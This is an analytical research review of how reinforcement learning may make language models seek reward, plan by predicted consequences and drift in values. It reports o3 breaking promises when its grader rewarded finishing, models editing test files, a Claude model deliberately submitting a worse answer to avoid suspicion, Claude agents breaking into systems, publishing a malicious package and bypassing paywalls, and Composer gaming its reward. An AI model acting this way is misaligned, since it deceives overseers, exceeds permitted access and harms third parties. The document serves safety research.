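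Real training is more complicated, because an update on one task changes weights that the model uses for others. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test claims that they have mostly just argued about. The framework predicts that if developers make training more varied without using more computing power, strategies that work across environments will gain on those that work in only one.

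The arithmetic above can illustrate why. Suppose developers can run 10,000 updates, and two traits each start at 1 percent. One is a trick that works in a single environment and adds 0.2 to the reward there. The other is a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward, which adds only 0.02 but works everywhere. If the developers use five environments, each gets 2,000 updates, and the trick becomes dominant in its environment before the general strategy does. If they use 1,000 environments, each gets ten updates, which raise the trick only to about 6 percent. The general strategy still benefits from all 10,000 updates and passes 50 percent after about 230.

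This example assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over fully to the rest. If nothing carried over, the general strategy would lose its advantage. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model, where the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in the starting rate. In this model, making reward-seeking rarer before training would delay it but not prevent it permanently.

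The same mathematics suggests that developers may be able to improve the outcome by acting before heavy reinforcement learning begins. The research group Geodesic uses a toy model to study how a model's state at that point affects the result, and describes a rich-get-richer effect. If good motives are already common and score well, training may mostly strengthen them. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, it is also far from certain that training will produce models that aim at reward or something close to it, partly because developers can change the training so that well-meaning motives score almost as well as those aims.

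### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

Højmark and colleagues provide the best evidence that this happens in a real training run. They tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at four points in one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. A version that does what its developers want usually behaves just like one that does what its grader rewards, because graders mostly reward what developers want. The researchers therefore gave the versions false beliefs in which the two differed.

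Stating these beliefs in a prompt might not have worked, because a capable model may doubt them or suspect a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. The researchers instead trained each version further on thousands of invented style guides, meeting transcripts and news articles. In some of the documents given to one copy of a version, OpenAI's graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy of the same version got documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

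The researchers had first tried documents about one party at a time, which produced confusing results. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and began using comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal was to help users might copy the grader's taste if it inferred that users shared it. Putting the two parties in direct conflict rules out this explanation.

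Let R₁ be the share of programs that use comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the other party prefers loops, and R₂ the share when the preferences are the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = log(R / (1 − R))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers used log-odds because a model that already uses a style 95 percent of the time can increase that use by only five percentage points, however strongly it responds.

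They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU laws. They retrained 36 copies of each saved version, one for each combination of six pairings, three features of coding style and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late versions in every pairing that included the grader. The gaps in the other pairings changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, which should have widened all the gaps. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on some other tests, including one of more realistic programming exercises.

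Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set said that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished.

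| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it had seen any of the invented documents, so they didn't create the dishonesty. Most of it disappeared once the documents led the model to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

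In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its work was usually graded on whether the tests passed. It made the commitment and then broke it. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

The researchers tested their method on copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each of which they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The researchers think this copy had learned its role poorly, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

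The result has important limits because it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training on documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the versions lacked the safety training that a released model gets. The four parties leave out other things a model might follow, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

### Whether other models do the same

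vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This is a reason not to assume that all such training makes models seek reward, though it may also reflect the set-up. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked, and they warn that on a new model a null result would be hard to interpret.

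They did find an effect in two models that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, had trained to hack tests. Redwood had rewarded the models for passing the tests without checking how they passed, and both learned to edit the test files. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders as well as how to edit tests. Kimi's smaller shift is consistent with Redwood's impression that Kimi had internalized the training less.

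*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four games with deliberate loopholes, including one where they could tamper with the reward and one where they evaluated themselves. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Evidence on leading commercial models is less systematic. Højmark and colleagues collected results that developers and the independent evaluator METR published between April and June 2026, and added their own figures for o3.

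| Model | What the evaluators measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late versions | Written reasoning about the grader, in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking | 30–32% of transcripts |
| o3, early and late versions | Final actions aimed at the grader, in the same tests | 39–42% of transcripts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Internal signs of grader awareness that the model did not write down | About 5% of sampled training episodes |
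| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating that METR detected in its standard agent set-up | The highest rate of any public model METR had evaluated |

These rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models. A high rate of cheating also doesn't prove that a model seeks reward, because a model can cheat from habit. GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. This looks more deliberate than a habit, but it could also be a routine that training had strengthened.

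Anthropic found better evidence inside Claude Fable 5, which represented training environments differently according to how easy they were to hack. This distinction grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, whereas Turner's trash-grabbing machine could earn reward without one. One case from Claude Mythos suggests why a score alone can mislead. The model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

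### From hacking to wider misconduct

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the company's production training. According to Højmark and colleagues, the study showed that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can lead to misconduct on requests unlike those in training. The proposed explanation is that the model learns to distinguish the grader's approval from the task's real purpose, and to pursue approval.

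This explanation suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that behaviour they would normally forbid is acceptable. A model that exploits a loophole is then following its instructions, so the reward no longer teaches it to act against what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly works, but that the model may still generalise badly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which common remedies can leave misconduct that appears only when something in the context triggers it. Fixing the faulty tasks avoids this risk because the model then gets no reward for the hack, but developers first have to find the faults.

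Reward-seeking could also weaken safety training, because a model punished for lying may learn only that this particular grader penalises lies. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, training against deception generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. A good test result is then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because the test includes the kind of grader that a reward-seeking model tries to satisfy.

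### How dangerous a reward-seeker would be

An agent that seeks only a high score on its current task is in some ways less dangerous than the planner Byrnes describes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that two copies of such an agent don't generally share a goal, since each seeks its own reward, and that developers could satisfy many of them with few resources. It argues that these agents are easier to defend against than schemers with long-term goals but more likely to arise, and that vastly superhuman versions would probably still pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

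Meinke thinks that leading models now tend to converge on reward-seeking, and cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Training had surely never rewarded this particular act, so Meinke concludes that the models worked it out from a general aim of scoring well. That is reasonable, but a general habit of getting past obstacles might also explain the break-in. To test which explanation is right, researchers would need to change what the models believed about the grader, as in the o3 experiment, and see whether the break-ins stopped.

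Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training on human feedback, described a worse outcome in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". Training might produce systems that seek influence and score well because good scores help them gain it, and such systems could eventually take control from people. The evidence from o3 supports one part of this account, that a model's good behaviour can depend on what it expects to score well. It supports the rest much less, because a takeover would also require models that can carry out long plans. Those models would need either a lasting goal or a situation in which seizing control of the grader looks like the best way to score.

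These findings strengthen the case for grading the explicit reward function "partial", but they don't justify raising the grade to "present". In at least one large training run, more reinforcement learning made a model's choices, including whether to lie, depend more on what it thought would score well. But the clearest evidence comes from versions that OpenAI had not yet given safety training. The process also differs from that in a brain-like AGI, where reward would create the agent's wants from nothing. The late version of o3 already had a concept of graders, and reinforcement learning seems to have given that concept more influence over its behavior.

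## Evidence that language-model agents plan by predicted consequences

The late version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, so in that experiment it based its choice on a predicted result. Byrnes's account of a ruthless AGI assumes that the machine uses consequentialist planning of this kind in everything it does.

### Four parts of a plan

Suppose an agent looks after an online shop and the site goes down. Restarting the server has a 90 percent chance of bringing the site back, but it loses the orders in progress. Undoing the latest software update has only a 70 percent chance of working but loses nothing. An agent that plans by consequences picks the action a with the highest value of

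sum over outcomes s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × U(s′)

where s is the present situation, P(s′ | s, a) is the agent's estimate of how likely a is to lead to outcome s′, and U(s′) is how desirable that outcome is to the agent. If a working site is worth 10 and losing the orders costs 4, restarting scores 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 and undoing the update scores 0.7 × 10 = 7. The agent undoes the update.

To do this, the agent needs a world model, which supplies P, and several candidate actions. It has to compare the actions' predicted results, using U or something that does the same job, and base its choice on that comparison. If it learns that a backup has already saved the orders, restarting scores 9 and the agent should switch to it.

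Researchers can test for each part separately, and an agent may have some without the others. For instance, it might predict what a restart does and still restart servers only because it always has. The tests also depend on what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models of how an environment changes. For planning, the model needs to predict what follows from an action, though not every detail.

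Competent behaviour alone is poor evidence that an agent plans by predicted consequences. Engineers have written a lot about failed updates, and a model trained on their writing might undo a failed update because they usually did. It would then be copying the result of their planning without predicting the consequences itself.

Psychologists had a similar problem with animals, because a rat that presses a lever for food may want the food or may just have a habit of pressing. To find out which, researchers put the rat off the food somewhere away from the lever, for example by making the rat ill after it eats, and then return it to the lever. A rat that now presses less was acting on its expectation of the food, while one that presses as before was acting from habit.

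The same test is less conclusive for a language model. The engineers would have restarted the server if the orders had been safe, and their writing reflects this, so a model that imitated them well would also switch to restarting it. The test is therefore more convincing in situations that human writing doesn't cover, or when researchers can change a prediction inside the model.

### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

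*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves mathematically that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state. The chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Someone else gives the agent its goals, and its chance of success must be close to the best possible for every goal in a large set.

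The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose the shop's server keeps crashing, and an observer wants to know how often the agent expects a restart to work. The observer tells the agent to restart the server after each of the next 100 crashes and to aim for either "at most k restarts work" or "more than k restarts work", showing its choice by its first action. A capable agent picks "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. If it switches at about k = 90, it is acting as though a restart works about 90 percent of the time, even if it never states a probability.

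The estimate is imprecise because the two goals are about equally easy near the changeover, where a slightly imperfect agent might pick either. The number of successes in n restarts typically varies by √(np(1 − p)), where p is the chance that one restart succeeds. For n = 100 and p = 0.9, the number of successes varies by 3, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.03 in p. For n = 400, it varies by 6, and the uncertainty falls to 0.015. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so an agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumptions that the agent sees everything and acts deterministically, and shows that somewhat less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

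This is good evidence for the world model but little evidence for the rest of planning. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could recover the probabilities from it, even though looking up an action involves no comparison of results. The theorem also requires an agent to be good at every goal in the set, and how closely today's language-model agents meet that condition is an empirical question.

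Richens and colleagues infer an agent's world model from its behaviour and a known goal. Planning produces behaviour from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour and a world model. Because the theorem assumes a known goal, it can't show what an agent would pursue if nobody gave it one.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known evidence of planning inside a language model. The evidence comes from rhyming poetry written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. Because the model writes one word at a time, the researchers expected it to improvise, writing whatever seemed natural and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

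Researchers gave a language model the first line of a rhyming couplet about a man who sees a carrot. The line ended in "grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how the model chose "rabbit", the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made up of 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had helped activate them.

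The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break in the original model and added a feature for "green", which changed the probable last word. The same change at any other position had no effect. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed words in the middle of the line, which then led up to "habit". So the model had been choosing the earlier words to suit the ending.

In a repeat of the test on 25 randomly chosen poems, with either "rabbit" or "green" added, the model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time. In one poem about moonlight, the original second line ended in "peaceful night". With "rabbit" added, the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which makes sense with the new ending but no longer rhymes.

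The experiment is strong evidence that a target can form in advance and shape the steps towards it, because the steps changed when the researchers altered the target. It also shows two candidate words active at once. But the target was a word, not a consequence of an action, and nothing in the experiment shows the model comparing how good the two finished lines would be. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave satisfying insight into roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their examples are selected successes.

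Later work suggests that this kind of planning is common but rarely strong. *What's the plan?* used simpler methods on many models and could change a rhyme, or the answer to a question, by altering the model's internal activity in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui compared three families of open models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But when they swapped that activity between runs to test whether the models relied on it, only Gemma-3-27B did.

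The two papers' findings probably differ because their experiments test slightly different things. Pushing a model towards a word shows that it can use a target it is given, but not that it would have formed the target by itself. A network can also contain information about a rhyme without that information affecting what it writes.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if the same internal representation causes both the planned word and the earlier words that lead up to it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For instance, a feature for "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a" before the word, and removing the feature changes which article it writes. On rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering them towards a word produced some planning,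 with more in larger models.

These experiments cover a few words of text produced without any written reasoning. An agent that works for hours can write its plan down, so it doesn't have to keep the whole plan inside the network.

### Whether the written plan drives the action

Agents usually write reasoning before they act, often listing options and predicting the result of each. If the text causes the action, researchers can read the plan. But the text may instead be a plausible story about a choice the model made in some other way.

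Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned to add numbers by one process and to explain its addition by another. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated that the sum was about 92 while another computed that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. However, the model gave this explanation after answering, and reasoning written before an answer has more chance to affect it.

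Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can be a justification for an answer it already had in mind. *What's the plan?* cites 2023 experiments in which Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify them. Newer reasoning models do this too, according to the same paper. A model that argues for an answer it was nudged towards must have been considering that answer before it wrote the argument. Written reasoning may also become a less complete record of how models reach their answers, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

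A better test of whether reasoning matters is to change the facts it relies on. In September 2026, Anthropic did this in an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target in a security exercise. The models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. For the three incidents it studied in depth, Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the record, often after editing the evidence they saw.

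| Model | What its reasoning stated | What Anthropic tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it could reach was a simulation | Adding clearer signs that it was real | Behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | At first that it had reached a replica of the internet, later that the internet was real | Running the episode again | It usually continued the attack, although it had stopped the first time |
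| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its target was a real company that belonged to the exercise | Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It attacked much less often |

Mythos 5's stated belief seems to have had little effect on its actions. As the signs that the internet was real became clearer, the model more readily acknowledged that it might be causing harm, but it carried on. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding record were also much more likely to think the internet was real. Anthropic at first accepted the model's statements as a guide to what it believed, but now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based on them.

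Mythos 5 may still have been planning. An agent that cared only about finding the secret wouldn't change its choice after learning about harm to strangers. Mythos 5 also wrote several times in its reasoning that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, which fits an agent that chooses steps by whether they will help with the task. Opus 4.7's behaviour did depend on the facts, but this evidence is also ambiguous because the added clues concerned permission. A model that follows the rule "attack only authorised targets" would respond to those clues without predicting anything.

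Researchers could test for planning more directly by changing only whether the attack would reveal the secret, much as the o3 experiment changed which action would score well.

### A planner in the surrounding program

Developers can also build the comparison of results into the program around the model, where people can read it. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao et al., 2023) describes an agent built this way, called RAP. One of RAP's tests was Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which the agent rearranges stacks of blocks one move at a time.

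RAP prompts a language model to propose moves from the current arrangement, then prompts the same model to act as a world model and describe the arrangement after each move. It repeats this from each predicted arrangement to build a tree of possible futures. It scores the steps partly by the probability the model assigns to the move and partly by how many of the puzzle's goals the predicted arrangement meets.

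The tree quickly gets too large to explore completely, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that divides its effort between promising moves and neglected ones. At each point it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + w × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average score of the futures the program has explored through that move, N is how often it has visited the present arrangement, n is how often it has tried the move from there, and w sets how strongly it favours neglected moves. Suppose w = 1 and the program has visited an arrangement 16 times. It has tried one move 12 times with an average score of 0.6, and another four times with an average of 0.4. The formula gives 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08 for the first and 0.4 + 0.83 = 1.23 for the second, so the program looks further into the second before it settles on a plan.

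On plan generation, a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model using RAP scored 33 percent higher, in relative terms, than GPT-4 did by writing out its reasoning. RAP's search more than made up for GPT-4's much greater ability. The gain also suggests that LLaMA could predict the effects of moves fairly well, though it made poor use of those predictions when it wrote a plan without search.

RAP clearly has all four parts of planning, because the researchers built them in. Changing the goal arrangement changes the scores, and therefore the chosen plan. But planning with blocks is an easy case, because a sentence or two can describe the whole world and a program can count how many goals an arrangement meets. Longer plans are also harder, since a world model that predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time gets an entire six-step plan right about 74 percent of the time, but a 50-step plan only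 about 8 percent. An agent running an online shop would also need a way to score a predicted future with annoyed customers, a working site and three lost orders.

### Agents that worked around restrictions

Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret, because nobody designed the tasks to separate planning from habit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

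Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports a case involving vote totals from the US state of Georgia, apparently an example of the restricted data. The totals were public in aggregate, but access to the dashboard normally cost money. Claude requested a token that let it query the dashboard without anyone's authorisation. It did not read or change any voter registration records.

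According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, Anthropic describes most of the cases of unintended behavior in its Claude evaluations as "persistence". In these cases, the model could not finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The tasks were mundane, such as searching the web or filling in forms.

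One explanation is that Claude was seeking an outcome, and took a certain step because it predicted that the step would get the data. Claude used different workarounds for different obstacles, which supports this explanation. A memorised response to access tokens would not help with the limits of a fetching tool.

A general enough habit could explain the same cases. Training that rewards finished tasks strengthens whatever the model did when its first attempt failed, which was often to try something else. After enough of this training, the model might try another way whenever it is blocked, without predicting the result, much as the rat presses the lever. The case of the sensitive form fits this explanation slightly better, because an agent that predicted the result of submitting the form should have foreseen that a real organisation would receive it, unless that result didn't affect its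 choice.

Making the workaround useless would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose Claude already had the Georgia totals in an open file, and the locked dashboard offered nothing more. An agent seeking the outcome would use the file, while an agent with the habit might still request the token as soon as it met the lock. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, but this doesn't favor either explanation, because both kinds of agent could respond to instructions.

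The break-in by Mythos 5 is better evidence of outcome-seeking. To upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, registered, and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

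Looking for cryptocurrency has no obvious connection with the secret in the exercise, and makes sense only as preparation for later steps. A habit of trying another way doesn't easily explain such a chain of steps. Imitation might explain some of it, since security researchers have described many similar attacks, but the model still had to fit the pieces to the obstacles it met. Habit explains the ordinary cases fairly well, but the worst one seems to have needed at least some planning.

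Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to avoid oversight in any of the incidents. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, whereas Byrnes worries most about agents with preferences about outcomes weeks or months away.

### How close this comes to the brain-like design

In a brain-like AGI, a value function trained by reward would score every plan on the same scale, so it would compare honest plans with dishonest ones without being prompted. Language-model agents have some of the same parts, but these parts have different origins and don't always work together.

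| Part | Evidence in language-model agents | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Models can predict the results of many actions when asked, but it is unclear how often they do so before acting | Partial, close to present |
| Several candidate actions | "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and RAP explores many moves | Partial |
| Comparison of predicted results | Clear only where researchers added a planner; written comparisons may not drive the choice | Partial |
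| Choice that depends on predicted results | Clear for o3 in tests about its grader, and for RAP; signs of harm had little effect on Mythos 5 | Partial |

When they plan, language-model agents differ most from the brain-like design in how they compare options. RAP scored moves using a rule for one puzzle and the probability the model assigned to each move, and anyone could inspect or replace the rule. A model that weighs options in written reasoning may be copying how people deliberate, including their reluctance to consider some options at all.

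Byrnes does not expect this to last as systems become more capable. He argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that either language models will keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and never reach superintelligence, or somebody will modify them to use the full power of consequentialism, making them ruthless by default. The evidence so far is too limited to test this prediction, because it covers only tasks of a few words, a few moves or at most a day or two.

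Consequentialist planning as a whole gets the grade "partial", like each of its parts.

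## How an agent's values can shift while it is in use

An agent that plans needs some way of judging outcomes, such as the scores for a working site and lost orders in the online-shop example. If the agent keeps learning, those judgements may change along with its knowledge. A month later, it might readily restart the server because it now gives little weight to lost orders. Value drift is a lasting change in an agent's aims, as opposed to its knowledge or abilities.

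### Correction by reward and drift through notes

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a brain-like AGI as running two learning algorithms at once. One updates its beliefs, as when a person learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda without changing what they want. The other updates its desires, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. Together they make the AGI's desires match the reward function more and more closely, including the parts its designers got wrong.

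Recall the warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 whenever it rests its arm on the scale under the shelf. Its value function may at first give resting a value of 0. Leaving later rewards aside, each rest then closes a fixed share α of the gap between the estimate and the reward:

gap after n corrections = (1 − α)ⁿ × gap at the start

With α = 0.1, less than a tenth of the gap remains after 22 rests. The robot's original values soon make little difference, because the reward function determines where its values end up.

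An agent with fixed weights and a text memory has no such correction. The notes it stores and rereads can change its priorities, but no score pulls them towards a set target. In a crude model, each note shifts the agent's priorities by a small amount d. After 100 notes, the total shift is typically about 10d if the directions are random, but 100d if they are all the same. A consistent direction is quite possible, because the agent reads its old notes before it writes new ones.

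This model leaves out the weights, which limit the agent's drift to some extent. The same trained language model reads every note, and if it was trained to be honest, it may ignore a note that recommends lying. A brain-like AGI drifts towards a target that its programmers wrote, perhaps badly. An agent with notes has no such target, but its original training always affects how it responds to its notes.

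Byrnes considers a design similar to the second one as a remedy for the first. Programmers could stop updating an AGI's desires at some point and let only its beliefs keep changing. He thinks this could reduce the exploitation of errors in the reward function, but the AGI's desires would then depend on what it happened to experience before the updates stopped, and it would have to apply them to concepts it learned later. He has no solution and sees problems with either choice. The remedy also requires a clean split between beliefs and desires, which a language-model agent lacks because notes about facts and notes about what matters both enter the model as text in its context.

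### Training by the incentives of a job

Before release, developers can choose a model's training tasks and remove those that reward misconduct. After release, an agent that keeps learning is trained on whatever work people give it, and its score is a result such as a sale or a satisfied reply. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to how jobs change people. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulating others. The essay adds that many tasks last for weeks, which might also favour the long-range planning that worries Byrnes.

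*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that trains an agent while people use it. In one test, another language model plays a student who asks the agent to do school mathematics homework but doesn't want to look as if they used AI. If an answer contains bold text, numbered lists or boxed results, the student asks for a revision.

The system learns from these replies in two ways. A judging model scores each of the agent's answers as good, bad or neutral, based on what the student wrote next. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also turns it into a hint, such as an instruction to write in plain sentences. The system then compares how likely the agent is to produce each piece of text with and without the hint:

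push = log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without it), limited to between −1 and 1

If the hint cuts the probability of a bold marker from 30 to 3 percent, the difference in log probability is −2.3, which the system limits to −1. Training then makes the marker less likely even when no hint is present.

The student's opening message never mentions the preference, so the agent can only know it from earlier sessions. Wang and colleagues counted the agent as adapted once its first answer satisfied the student in three sessions in a row. This took an average of 19.2 sessions when the student was the only user, and 11.6 when the model also learned from a simulated teaching assistant who graded the homework and a simulated teacher who commented on it. Mem0, which stores memories outside the model, needed 13.4 and 13.6 sessions in the same two settings. A job's incentives can thus shape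 an agent through its notes about as quickly as through its weights, although no reward calculation corrects the notes.

The experiment measured a change in writing style, which is much less than a change in values. An agent can learn to avoid bold text without becoming more willing to deceive. To find out whether the agent had become more willing to deceive, Wang and colleagues would have needed to test it on an unrelated task, such as a request to help an employee hide a mistake from a manager. The example does show that the agent's training signal depends very little on anyone except the user. The student is content, so the agent can't tell from the student's replies that it is helping to mislead a teacher.

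Live training has already taught a commercial agent to avoid bad scores. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor at first discarded examples in which its agent Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

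This drift is the brain-like kind, because Composer's habits moved towards what the reward function scored. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users complain when they don't get what they need, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. That is a fair point about coding, but it applies less to cases like the homework, where the user is satisfied and somebody else is harmed.

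### Reflection that simplifies many values into a few

Values could also change because an agent thinks about them. Richard Ngo describes this process in *Value systematization*, his term for when an agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. His main example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. He compares this to Newton's mechanics becoming a special case of general relativity.

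Unlike scientists, who must still fit the data when they simplify their beliefs, an agent that simplifies its values has no data to fit. Ngo therefore proposes that it balances simplicity against conservatism, which means keeping the values and goals it already has. Utilitarians, for example, give simplicity unusual weight, so they accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant.

Suppose an airline's support agent values honesty, kindness to passengers and saving the company money. A passenger who missed a flight to a funeral asks for a refund that the rules don't allow. The agent grants it and writes in its memory that it put kindness first because kindness keeps passengers' trust. It records similar reasons after a dozen other conflicts between its values. When it later tidies its notes, it replaces them with one line saying that its aim is to keep passengers' trust.

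The agent now values honesty as a means to trust instead of for its own sake. Its behaviour may stay the same for months, because honest answers usually do keep people's trust. The difference appears when a lie would keep that trust better, for instance when the airline has lost a bag and the passenger hasn't noticed. Ngo similarly worries that an AGI's wish to appear trustworthy could turn into a wish for influence over people. He also gives harmless cases, such as obedience and human morality merging into a wish to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

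*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists several things that could set this off:

- Values conflict, as helpfulness and honesty sometimes do, and the agent ranks them to settle the matter.
- Developers ask for reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.
- The agent meets a situation for which people have no clear preferences, so it has to work out what they would want.
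- The agent's picture of the world changes. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing over and above psychological continuity, and went on to argue that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future but not about other people. An AI that stopped believing in consciousness might similarly revise its concern for conscious beings.

Such reflection matters more when an agent has lasting memory, because the agent can save its conclusions about its values and start from them next time. Copies that share the memory can also adopt those conclusions.

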